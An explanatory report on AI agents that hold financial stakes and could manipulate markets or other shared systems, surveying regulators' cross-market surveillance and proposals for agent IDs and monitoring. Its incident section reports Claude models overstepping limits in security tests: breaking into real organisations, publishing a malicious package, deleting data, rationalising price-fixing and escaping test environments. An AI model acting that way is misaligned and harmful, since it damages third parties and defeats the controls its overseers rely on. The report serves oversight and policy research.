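Some agents control cryptocurrency directly. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, free software that can give a language model the private keys to a digital wallet. Whoever has the keys can spend the money, so the agent doesn't need a broker. The sums are uncertain. The best figure the paper cites is an unaudited total of more than $3 million in payments between agents on a platform called Virtuals.

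Payments between agents are also poor evidence of stakes. An agent that pays another agent for a weather forecast doesn't gain or lose when the temperature changes. The $3 million doesn't measure how much agents hold in assets and bets, which is what matters for manipulation.

Agents on prediction markets are harder to count, because Polymarket's wallets are anonymous. Robinhood's prediction-market business grew about sevenfold in a year, and Tenev said it was adding contracts on individual companies' earnings, revenue and other business figures. He also plans to let agents trade more kinds of asset. If those include the new contracts, an agent could bet on a company's subscriber count and then open a few subscriptions. This would be worth doing only if the count were very close to the contract's threshold.

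### What else the agents can do

Robinhood's customers first connected their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Tenev told investors that customers can now use agents inside the Robinhood app and no longer need outside tools such as Claude Code or Codex. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, that can write and run programs on the user's computer.

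Because MCP is not specific to finance, a customer can connect the same agent to a brokerage, an email account and a company database, and each connection adds to the agent's reach. An agent that works only inside Robinhood's app probably has less reach, because Robinhood decides which tools it gets.

Agents can also spend money on ordinary purchases. Fortune (2026) reported that Robinhood gives a customer's agent a virtual card number, which the customer can delete at any time. The customer can also set a monthly cap and request alerts for purchases above a chosen amount. Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for agents too. These controls work well against an agent that overspends. They do much less against an agent that tries to move a shared system while spending little or no money. For example, the marketing agent's 150 false complaints cost nothing.

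An agent's connections show only the reach someone has given it, but several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can gain much more on its own.

### The security-test incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). It later found a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examines what the models did and why.

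Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to pay for a phone number with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked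 login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

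The models were trying to retrieve the flag and had no side stake, such as a bet or an asset that would gain value if the attacks succeeded. Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". The incidents are therefore evidence of reach and recklessness, but not of the motive a side stake would create.

They do show that a list of an agent's permissions can badly understate its reach. Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access, but it got an account from which it could publish software to strangers. One of the few things that slowed it down was not having a few dollars for a phone number. An agent with a virtual card might have been able to buy one without coming close to its monthly spending cap.

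The incidents also give some evidence about whether a model would hold back out of concern for other people. Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the record. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

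In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Before every such action, the newer models correctly stated that they were in a simulation, so the test may not predict what they would do to real systems.

The conditions were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But those filters detect hacking. They probably wouldn't stop an agent that posts false complaints or buys shares just before the close, because it is using its accounts in the normal way.

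The assessment also mentions a case closer to market manipulation, a test of business behaviour in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to justify fixing prices, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. So a language model that can recognise manipulation won't necessarily refuse to carry it out.

OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The test gave the model internet access by design, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

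### Where stake and reach meet

An agent with an average Robinhood account can afford a stake but not an expensive push. In the earlier Bitcoin example, the break-even bet cost $1,220, less than the average balance of $1,700. But the agent also had to buy $3 million of Bitcoin, which would take the entire balances of about 1,800 average accounts, all spent within the same few seconds.

A typical customer's agent can't move a deep market by trading alone. It might move the price of a thinly traded share, or affect something that words or edits can change, like Emanuel Fabian's missile report or the Ukraine war map. An agent with a brokerage connection, an email account and permission to post has the tools to try, but it may not hold a contract that settles on something those tools can affect.

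The stake and the reach can also belong to different agents that work for the same principal. Suppose a shop owner has one agent that manages her investments and another that writes her social media posts. The investment agent has bought options on a small restaurant chain. It asks the social media agent for a post about food poisoning at one of the chain's branches, and the social media agent writes it as an ordinary task. Neither agent would look dangerous to someone who inspected only that agent, as in the experiment where a language model wrote posts for a separate trading program.

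A large bank or trading firm could give its agents enough money to move a deep market. It would also have compliance staff and supervisors watching its trades, which an individual customer usually doesn't have.

Counts of accounts can't show whether any agent has disturbed a system to benefit its own position. To confirm a case, an investigator would need to know that an agent controlled the position, that the same agent or a connected one caused the disturbance, and that the position gained from it. The security-test incidents have unusually detailed records of what each model did, but those models had no position to benefit.

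### What the Bank of England has said

The Bank of England has considered this possibility, although it has written much more about a different one. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that trading models might learn that they make more money in periods of market stress, and so act "to increase the likelihood of such events". For instance, a model could profit from stress if it held options that gain value when prices fall. The committee added that manipulation might emerge without the human manager intending or knowing about it.

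It presented this as a future risk, since fully autonomous trading models did not yet seem to be widely used. The warning is short and doesn't appear in the executive summary. For financial markets, the summary focuses on *correlated positions*. If many firms rely on similar models or data, they may buy the same assets and then sell together when prices fall, which makes the fall worse.

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (reported by Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall named herding and closer links between important parts of the market as possible risks. He also said part of the Bank's job was to ask whether there was a new risk it hadn't thought of.

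The Bank's view had shifted somewhat by April 2026. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that financial firms had still not adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps quickly. She also wrote that the Bank is working with authorities abroad to simulate when trading agents might herd. The same work could explore how an agent's objectives should take account of public policy. That would matter for deliberate disturbance too, since an objective of profit alone leaves out the harm to others.

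Breeden went further in her speech *Agents of change* (2026), given at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026. The Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough, but Breeden said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human check every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, attributes the change to rapid developments in areas such as payments and trading by agents.

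Breeden also warned of a "market meltdown". According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she was concerned that many agents might respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, which is different from agents attacking the market. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reports that her "most proximate" concern was the effect of more capable AI on cyber security.

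Wang and Saxena note that in June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee also asked about herding, sending the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, 13 questions about trading agents that make correlated decisions.

### Acting alike and acting on purpose

Herding and deliberate disturbance can look the same on a price chart. Suppose 400 agents sell a company's shares in the same minute and the price collapses. If they all sold because they had read the same bad news, nobody planned the collapse, and most of them probably got a worse price because the others were selling too. But if another agent had bought options that gain from a fall and then invented the news, that agent caused the collapse for profit. It would have had no reason to invent the news without the options, while the 400 agents would have sold on the news with or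 without options of their own.

The two problems therefore require different evidence. To judge the risk of herding, a regulator needs to know how similar the agents' models, data and positions are. To find a deliberate push, it needs to connect one agent's actions with what that agent or its principal stood to gain. A survey of how banks use AI could help assess herding but would probably miss a deliberate push, especially if the agent belonged to a marketing firm.

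Herding can also let someone deliberately move a market with much less money. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position in a stock and showed them one fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. When the researchers put 400 agents that behaved this way into a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. The models also sold when they read a real fake press release from 2000, which wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The man who wrote it had bet that the shares would fall, and investors who believed it drove the price down by selling.

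The simulated crash depends on agents each selling everything in a single order, at almost the same time. Real customers' agents hold different shares and may check the news at different times. Also, 400 average Robinhood accounts, at $1,700 each, would together hold less than $700,000, too little to move a large company's share price much. A small company whose shares rarely trade would be an easier target, and Wang and Saxena also single out thinly traded stocks as where compromised agents could start a wider sell-off.

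## How do financial regulators catch schemes that span several markets?

Financial regulators combine the trading records of several markets, find the accounts that belong to the same person or firm, and ask why that trader accepted a loss in one market. The method is slow and expensive, and it works best against large traders on licensed exchanges. In the Polymarket case, the records that US regulators routinely combine included neither the bets nor the Bitcoin trades.

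### A gas trader on two exchanges

Amaranth Advisors was a US hedge fund that bet heavily on natural gas. According to the CFTC, Amaranth twice tried in early 2006 to push down the final price of a gas future on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) by selling thousands of contracts in the last half hour before they expired. On another market, ICE, it had larger bets that the price would fall, and those bets paid out according to the NYMEX price. Amaranth settled the case in 2009 for $7.5 million.

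NYMEX could see Amaranth's selling but not the bets on ICE that made it worthwhile, and ICE's gas market then had little federal oversight. A US Senate investigation found that when NYMEX told the fund to cut its positions in August 2006, Amaranth moved much of its trading to ICE. NYMEX had enforced its limit, but the fund's overall risk remained.

### Asking another exchange

US exchanges set up the Intermarket Surveillance Group in 1981 to deal with schemes that span several markets. Its members now include stock, options and futures exchanges in many countries. If an options exchange notices that someone bought many options just before a share price jumped, its investigators can ask the stock exchange who was buying the shares in those minutes, then compare the names with their own list of options buyers.

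A request has to name a product and a period, so somebody must already be suspicious to make one. It can confirm a suspected link between two markets but will rarely reveal one that nobody had thought of.

Two markets can also sign a *surveillance-sharing agreement*, which commits them to exchange information about trades and customers. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let stock exchanges list funds that hold Bitcoin, largely because the exchanges had no such agreement with a regulated Bitcoin market of significant size. In January 2024 it approved several funds. The exchanges listing them could get data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where Bitcoin futures trade, because they and the CME all belonged to the Intermarket Surveillance Group. The SEC reasoned that fraud in the Bitcoin market would probably affect the price of CME futures, which moves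 closely with Bitcoin's.

That reasoning is only partly reassuring. If a trader pushes up Bitcoin's price on Binance, CME's price will probably rise too, but CME's records show only who traded on CME, not who placed the orders on Binance.

### One record for US shares and options

The United States built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) so that investigators would not have to ask each stock market in turn. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers previously answered regulators' questions on blue paper forms and, from the late 1980s, electronically. Stock and options markets later built separate audit trails. Combining them was slow and error-prone, partly because two records of the same order might share no field.

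According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), CAT tracks each order for a US-listed share or option from its creation through any routing, change, cancellation or trade. The records give the time, the security, the price and quantity, whether the customer was buying or selling, and which broker or exchange handled the order. They also include a code for the customer. The broker scrambles the customer's taxpayer number before sending it, and CAT converts the result into the code. The same number always produces the same code, so a customer's accounts at different brokers share one code.

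Suppose a woman buys options on a small company through one broker at 3:40 p.m. and 50,000 of its shares through another at 3:59. Neither broker sees both orders, but in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) they carry the same customer code. A search for people who hold options on a company and buy many of its shares in the last minute of trading would find her. If her brother bought the shares instead, the codes would differ and the search would miss the pair.

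Investigators also need exchanges' and brokers' clocks to match. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds of official US time, but brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds. If two brokers record events less than a tenth of a second apart, investigators can't be sure which came first. That matters for high-speed trading but hardly at all for a ten-second attempt to push prices.

### What the audit trail has cost

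The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2012, and they reported it complete in July 2024. In 2016, the SEC estimated that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much, partly because trading was producing far more than the 58 billion records a day that the plan expected.

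Privacy objections have also changed what CAT contains. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. In 2020 the SEC told the exchanges that they no longer had to collect Social Security numbers or full dates of birth, and in 2025 it extended the exemption to Americans' names and addresses. In January 2026 it let them delete the personal details they already held. Investigators can still see that two orders came from the same customer, but they must get the customer's name from other sources, including the electronic version of the old blue forms. In 2024 a group of investors sued the SEC, arguing that recording everyone's trades without a warrant is an unconstitutional search.

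Exchanges and brokers have fought over who pays for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

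In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would own and run the system, Congress would fund it, and exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA, supports the change, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, so the exchanges still run CAT for now. Public funding might end the argument over fees, but it would make stock market surveillance depend on the annual federal budget.

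Even a perfect Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would miss a lot, because it doesn't cover futures, Bitcoin or prediction markets. If someone bought shares to win a bet on Polymarket, the CAT would show the share purchase but not the bet.

### Reports of large positions

An audit trail records trades, so to learn what a trader holds, an investigator has to add up all the earlier trades or get a separate report. US brokers report customers who hold 200 or more options on the same side of the same stock. In futures markets, the CFTC receives daily reports on large positions, with thresholds that vary by commodity, and can require the holder to say who controls the account. A separate SEC rule covers anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times that in a month.

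These thresholds keep the paperwork manageable and suit markets that only a large position can move, but they don't suit all-or-nothing contracts. In the earlier Bitcoin example, a regulator with a similar threshold would see the $3 million purchase and miss the $1,220 bet that justified it.

### The European rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, covers manipulation across linked products. A trader who buys physical wheat to move the price of a wheat future can break the same law as one who manipulates the future directly. The law also covers manipulation of benchmarks. Exchanges and firms that arrange trades must report suspicious orders to their national regulator, including orders that never led to a trade. A 2024 amendment requires national regulators to set up a system for exchanging order data for markets with significant cross-border trading.

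The EU has a separate law for wholesale electricity and gas, known as REMIT, which dates from 2011. Unusually, it combines trading records with physical data. Traders register, receive an identifying code, and report their orders and trades to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. ACER also receives data on how much capacity power stations and other facilities have available, so an analyst can compare a company's contracts with the hours when a plant was offline. In a case like Enron's phone request to the Las Vegas power plant, the analyst could see both the shutdown and Enron's position in the market, but not the call itself.

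### The case against Jane Street

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of moving the prices of bank shares to profit on options. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the regulator's interim order. The order's findings are provisional, and Jane Street denies manipulation.

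The options were on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks, and paid out according to where the index closed on the day they expired. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when the index opened sharply lower after a large bank's results disappointed investors. By 11:47 am, Jane Street had bought a net ₹43.7 billion (about $510 million) of the banks' shares and futures, more than anyone else. SEBI says this held the index up and made bets on a fall artificially cheap. During the same period, the firm built options positions that would gain as much from a fall as a bet against ₹321 billion of shares.

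From 11:49 Jane Street sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought. The index fell, and the firm made ₹7.35 billion (about $86 million) on its options that day.

This was possible because far more money depended on the index than was traded in the shares that made it up. SEBI calculated that Bank Nifty options trading that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the 12 stocks. About 1.6 million people traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks in the index. Most options traders therefore relied on a price that a much smaller group set.

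SEBI describes this pattern on 15 days. It says that on six other days, Jane Street traded aggressively towards the close to move the index's final level in favour of its options. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm in writing. In May the firm bought futures instead of shares, which SEBI took as an attempt to appear compliant.

### From a newspaper story to an order

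Press reports first alerted SEBI, India's securities regulator, to Jane Street's trading. Jane Street had sued a rival firm in New York, claiming that former employees had taken a secret trading strategy, and in April 2024 journalists reported that the strategy involved Indian options. SEBI began looking at Jane Street's trades that month. In July it asked the National Stock Exchange to examine them, and in August it met Jane Street, which sent a written explanation. In December SEBI noticed that volatility was unusual on days when options expired and that a few traders held by far the largest positions, and it set up a team to investigate.

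The investigators then had to establish who was trading. SEBI connected four companies, two in India and one each in Singapore and Hong Kong, through company accounts, a US broker's public filing and the janestreet.com email addresses on their account forms. The connection mattered because Indian rules stopped the two foreign companies from buying and selling shares within a day. One of the Indian companies lost money trading shares, while the foreign companies held large positions in futures and options. On their own, the Indian company's share trades would have seemed merely unsuccessful.

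SEBI grouped the four companies together, added up their profits in shares, futures and options, and went through selected days minute by minute. All the data came from one exchange, so the investigators didn't have to reconcile different clocks or ask another country for records. A similar investigation in the US would have been harder, because the SEC oversees shares and the CFTC oversees futures on broad stock indices.

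To measure whether Jane Street had pushed prices, SEBI added up the differences between the price of each of the firm's trades and the price of the trade before it. This is weak evidence of how far prices moved. By this measure, Jane Street's morning share purchases on 17 January added about 49,000 points to the index, and everyone else's trades took off slightly more. But the index opened at only about 46,600, so taken literally, it would have fallen below zero without Jane Street. The total is so large because prices constantly bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, and the measure attributes every upward bounce to buyers who accept the asking price. The measure does show that the firm was buying aggressively. Its share of trading is easier to interpret. While it was buying, Jane Street accounted for around 15 to 25% of the value traded in nearly all of the stocks.

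SEBI based its argument about motive on Jane Street's losses. On the 18 days it studied up to March 2025, Jane Street lost ₹2.0 billion trading the shares and futures within the day and made ₹44.7 billion on the options. It gained about 22 rupees for each rupee it lost, a ratio similar to that in the Mulheren case. SEBI argued that nobody would repeatedly buy so aggressively and then sell at a loss unless the purchases served some other purpose, and quoted India's Supreme Court: "Nobody intentionally trades for loss." This resembles Zhang's test of whether the trades would have made sense without the contracts.

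The ratio calls for some caution because SEBI started from the 30 days on which Jane Street had made the most from Bank Nifty options, and any trader's best days will show large gains. It would help to know how often the firm bought and reversed in the same way on days when its options lost money, but SEBI said it had not yet investigated the firm's other days.

The order impounded ₹48.4 billion, then worth about $570 million, as the alleged unlawful gain from all 21 days. SEBI didn't subtract the losses on the shares because it considered them a cost of the scheme. It also barred the four companies from trading until they deposited the money. By comparison, Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years.

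### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street told its staff in July 2025 that the trades were basic index arbitrage, which means buying one thing and selling a nearly identical thing at a higher price. If options imply a higher level for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to bet on a fall, as the firm did on the morning of 17 January. But the two sides of an arbitrage should be about the same size. According to SEBI, the options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases of shares and futures, so arbitrage could explain only a small part of it.

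The firm's lawyer also told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that two earlier reports, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department in December 2024, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes 17 January and most of the other days SEBI later called manipulated. If the firm has described them accurately, investigators looked at much the same trading and reached opposite conclusions. The lawyer also argued that the index's stocks rose at times when the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*).

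In late 2026 the two sides were still arguing about documents. Jane Street wanted full order logs, including the time of each order and who was on the other side of the trade. SEBI replied that those identities were irrelevant because it hadn't accused anyone of colluding with the firm. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reported that SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd". Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that the tribunal heard both sides on 21 October and reserved its decision. The trading ban ended when Jane Street deposited the money, but as of early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

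The first day on SEBI's list was in August 2023, and more than three years later there is still no final finding. In September 2026 SEBI brought a similar but smaller case, accusing two related companies of using futures trades to distort the prices of less liquid stocks and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

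Jane Street was also unusually easy to spot. SEBI noticed the firm's positions because they were among the largest in the market, and it chose which days to study based on the firm's profits. The suspected manipulators on Polymarket made far smaller bets, so a search that started with the biggest positions or the biggest winners would have missed them.

### Which prediction markets and crypto exchanges share data?

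Prediction markets registered with the CFTC, including Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange, must keep records of every order and show them to the CFTC. The CFTC also requires registered exchanges to make their traders keep records of their activity in the underlying market and produce them on request. If a contract settles on a price from another venue, the exchange must have rules or agreements that let it see its own traders' activity there.

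The rules let an exchange that lists a Bitcoin contract ask a winning trader for his Bitcoin trades, but the exchange has to suspect him first, and he might leave out an account. The rules also don't combine rival exchanges' customer records in a single database. Someone could therefore bet on both Kalshi and Polymarket and manipulate a price that settles contracts on both, without either company seeing the whole position. Some sharing happens voluntarily. For example, Kalshi has worked since 2025 with IC360, a company that looks for suspicious sports betting across several operators.

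Polymarket's main market is offshore. Its bets are visible on a public blockchain, which makes it more open than any stock exchange in that respect, but they carry no names. An investigator who finds a suspicious code in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can ask a broker whose it is, but there may be no broker who can identify the owner of a Polymarket wallet.

Crypto exchanges also differ in how easily others can get their trading data. In 2023, Coinbase agreed on terms for sharing surveillance data with US stock exchanges that wanted to list Bitcoin funds. Binance knows its customers' identities, and Abu Dhabi's financial regulator licensed Binance's global exchange in December 2025. US authorities could therefore ask their counterparts there for help, but they would need to know which orders to ask about. There is no announced agreement to match Binance's customers with Polymarket's wallets.

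| Market | Who can see the trades | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-listed shares and options | SEC and the exchanges, through CAT | Names, and any link to futures, crypto or bets |
| CME Bitcoin futures | CFTC, and other exchanges on request | Who traded Bitcoin elsewhere |
| Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange | CFTC | Customers' trades elsewhere, unless someone asks |
| Polymarket's offshore market | Anyone | Names |
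| Binance | Binance, and authorities that make a legal request | Any link to customers' bets |

Someone who bets on Polymarket's offshore market and trades on Binance to move Bitcoin's price leaves a full record of the bets and the trades, but nobody has a routine duty to combine the records.

### What made the system possible

SEBI could build its case because Jane Street traded on a licensed exchange, which had to examine the trades when the regulator asked. The exchange had kept every order, so investigators could reconstruct a morning's trading from more than a year earlier. The four companies had identified themselves when they opened their accounts. SEBI could also freeze their money, so the firm could not ignore the regulator.

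The law created each of these conditions, and markets that lack one show why it matters. Amaranth could move its bets from NYMEX to ICE because ICE did not yet have the same legal duties. Polymarket's offshore market has trading records but doesn't identify its customers.

These conditions are rarer outside finance. Météo-France had no reason to know who was betting on its thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, and the Institute for the Study of War never agreed to have its map used to settle bets. An AI agent that posts false complaints about a bank needs only a social media account. No regulator licenses such accounts or requires the platform to record what the agent's owner stands to gain.

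## What would cross-platform monitoring of AI agents need?

Catching an agent that profits by disturbing a shared system requires matching its stake on one service with its actions on another. This takes five things: an identifier that links each agent to its principal, a record of stakes, logs of agents' actions on target systems, a map of which systems feed which settlement sources, and a body with the authority to combine this information. Work on identifiers has begun, but the other four exist only in fragments, mostly in finance.

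Nobody seems to have published a complete design for cross-platform monitoring of AI agents. These five requirements are inferred from how regulators watch linked financial markets, and nobody has tried them on agents.

### The nearest proposals

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes the closest plan to cross-platform monitoring, though it is designed for financial firms. A monitor beside each AI model could block it within milliseconds, the firm would combine reports from all its models, regulators would collect anonymised data from many firms, and outside auditors would check the results. For example, several agents might split spoofing among themselves so that no single agent's orders look wrong. The firm would look for this by combining all its agents' orders. The plan covers only financial firms, so it would not apply to a social network or a weather station.

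*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) covers only monitoring within a single company. It lists the records a financial institution should keep, including a register of each agent's owner and purpose and a graph of which agents share models, tools or data.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that when agents from different organisations interact, an organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern those agents are part of. The report recommends pooled monitoring where organisations have agreed on common rules. On the open internet, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody is in a position to pool the monitoring.

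*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, calls for tracking agents' share of financial transactions and how closely those transactions cluster in time. These measurements would help regulators who worry about herding. None of these proposals is designed to match an agent's actions on one kind of service with a bet on another.

### An identifier that leads to the principal

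In the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a customer's orders carry the same code no matter which broker handles them. Agents would need a code that works across a prediction market, a social network and a power company's control system.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) described such an ID as a unique string with attached information, which might include the agent's past incidents or links to other agents it has created. A website would receive the ID when the agent visits, but only government authorities might see the user's identity. The ID would have to be protected against being altered on its way to the website, forged in the issuer's name, or, if genuine, attached to a different agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended limited trials and thought IDs were most justified for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people.

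Their ID belongs to an *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session, which is too narrow for this purpose. The marketing agent could buy its contracts in one session and post its complaints in another, under a different ID. The shop owner in the earlier example had one agent that held the stake and another that wrote the damaging post. To connect the stake to the posts in either case, the code has to lead to the principal.

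*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes *identity binding*, in which someone checks who a person or company is, then links them to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when needed. Existing logins can't do this job because they often rely on a token that lets the agent into a user's account on one service but can't link its activity there with its activity elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested identifiers that connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, and noted that purchases may warrant them.

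Few agents identify themselves in a way that websites can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that seven of the 30 prominent agents it documents publish stable names and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. The signature identifies the product but not the customer using it.

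Websites can recognise some agents that don't declare themselves. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' connections, timing and mouse movements. Under controlled conditions, a simple program used these records to distinguish six agents from one another, and from people and older web crawlers, with 100% accuracy. The program needed more than a few requests to do this well. It could identify a visitor as Claude, but it could not identify the user who had sent it.

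Agents also have a reason to hide that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that programs declaring themselves to be AI lose access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that would serve them if they claimed to be browsers. Large vendors lose less access because sites recognise their network addresses. The paper recommends signed requests, which would let small operators prove who they are too. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that signed requests also identify the user and state the agent's purpose, although its sample request lists the user as "anonymous".

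Above all, agents lack an ID issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare this with web encryption, where a free automated service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. No equivalent service exists for agents, and people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious place to get an ID. Reid and colleagues also use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to show why IDs need to lead to principals. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents for each known person.

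The US standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The agency took comments until April on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

### A record of stakes

Futures regulators receive daily reports on large positions, but such reports would miss many of the stakes that matter here, and no regulator wants a report on every five-dollar bet. It would be more practical for exchanges to keep complete records and answer questions when something looks suspicious elsewhere. Each record would need to show the stake's size, the outcome it pays on, and the source and time of settlement.

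Some of what cross-platform monitoring would need already exists. Robinhood keeps agents' trades in separate accounts. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent made a purchase, as Reid and colleagues describe. Mao and colleagues cover ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would let an automated contract distinguish an agent's transactions from a person's. Few services had adopted the standard by early 2026.

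But payment records don't show which way an agent bet, and they can miss some stakes entirely. If an agent sends $1,000 to a prediction exchange, the record doesn't show whether it bet on more than 5,000 complaints or fewer. The principal may also hold a stake through a broker that the agent never uses. And if the stake is a term in the agent's training reward, it appears only in the developer's files.

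### Logs of what agents do

Financial regulators monitor trading across platforms with audit trails such as CAT. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that platforms log by default the messages between agents, actions such as bids and calls to other software, and anything agents read from or write to shared memory. Current practice varies. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 10 provided detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

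The most useful log is often the target system's own. The social network already has a record of the 150 complaints and their times, but it would also need to know which principal was behind the accounts. Chan, Wei and colleagues think linking every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible, so a sensible log might cover only actions that change something for other people, such as posts, edits, orders and commands to machines.

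Monitors also need to be able to link logs from different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link the records. A signature commits the company to what it recorded, though it can't prove that a recorded action happened.

Even a complete log may not explain an action. Traditional trading algorithms follow written logic that an inspector can read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that with agents based on language models, the audit trail still shows what the agent ordered "but no longer why". US bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026, but the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. A record of stakes would at least give investigators a possible motive to test.

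### A map from bets to the systems behind them

The EU's energy regulators already match trades with power station data. To do something similar for agents, a monitor would have to know which systems can affect each stake.

The contract's rules usually name the source used to settle it, so the first link is often public. Someone then has to trace what feeds that source, as in these examples.

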